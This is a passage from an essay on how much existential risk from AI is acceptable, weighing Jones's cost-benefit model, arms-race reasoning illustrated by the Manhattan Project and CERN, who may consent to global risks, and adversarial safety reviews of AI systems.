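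The model offers a choice between AI now, at a fixed level of risk, and no AI at all. People alive today may lose years of life by waiting, but if the delay makes AI safer, later generations can have the same benefits at a lower risk. Someone who cares equally about later generations should therefore be much more willing to wait. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) argues that it could be worth spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year to reduce the danger, even if future generations count for nothing. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

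### Rivals and bystanders

A government may accept a risk in wartime that it would reject in peacetime. Bostrom considers a version of the Manhattan Project in which the scientists found a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Given the world population in 1945, that would have meant about 23 million expected deaths. But a government that feared Hitler would get the bomb first might still have gone ahead.

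The government's reasoning could even look sensible. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, so a bomb that ignites the air will do so whoever tests it. If the government thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the enemy would test one anyway, its own restraint would reduce the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The enemy could reason the same way, and both would test, even though there would be no risk if both held back. With AI, a second competitor could make matters worse, because each might make its own mistakes. Two independent projects that each carry a 1 per cent risk have a combined risk of almost 2 per cent.

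Fear of a rival can also be based on outdated information. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942, largely for practical reasons. The Americans did not know this, and their belief that they were in a race was one of their main reasons for speeding up. A developer who claims that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway should have to support that factual claim as carefully as the safety case.

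A risk to everyone, whatever its odds, also raises the question of who may accept it on their behalf. In Buck's account, a few men settled on three in a million as an acceptable risk for the whole world. That account is doubtful, but the project was secret, so nobody outside it could have objected. In 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater nuclear test might set off a reaction in the sea. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

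CERN published its safety arguments, so anyone could look for mistakes. But the governments that paid for the collider represented only a small part of humanity. Two opponents sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the project, and American courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the physics was right.

Getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and if one person could veto an experiment, there would be no experiments. A majority vote would not necessarily be fair either. Jones's model suggests that an old or sick person might gamble on longer life while a healthy young parent would not, and future generations cannot vote. People accept some risks from others, such as planes flying overhead, because they share in the benefits, the law limits the danger and victims can claim compensation, which would be impossible after extinction.

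AI companies currently make most of the decisions about the risks of their own systems. They would receive a large share of the profits but bear little of the harm, so they are poor judges of what risks everyone else should accept. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing a safety review between a team that estimates the risk and a team of devil's advocates that tries to show the danger is real. Scientists did something similar when they tried and failed to refute the warning about mirror bacteria. Reviewers of an AI system would need the same freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and somebody would need the authority to act on it.
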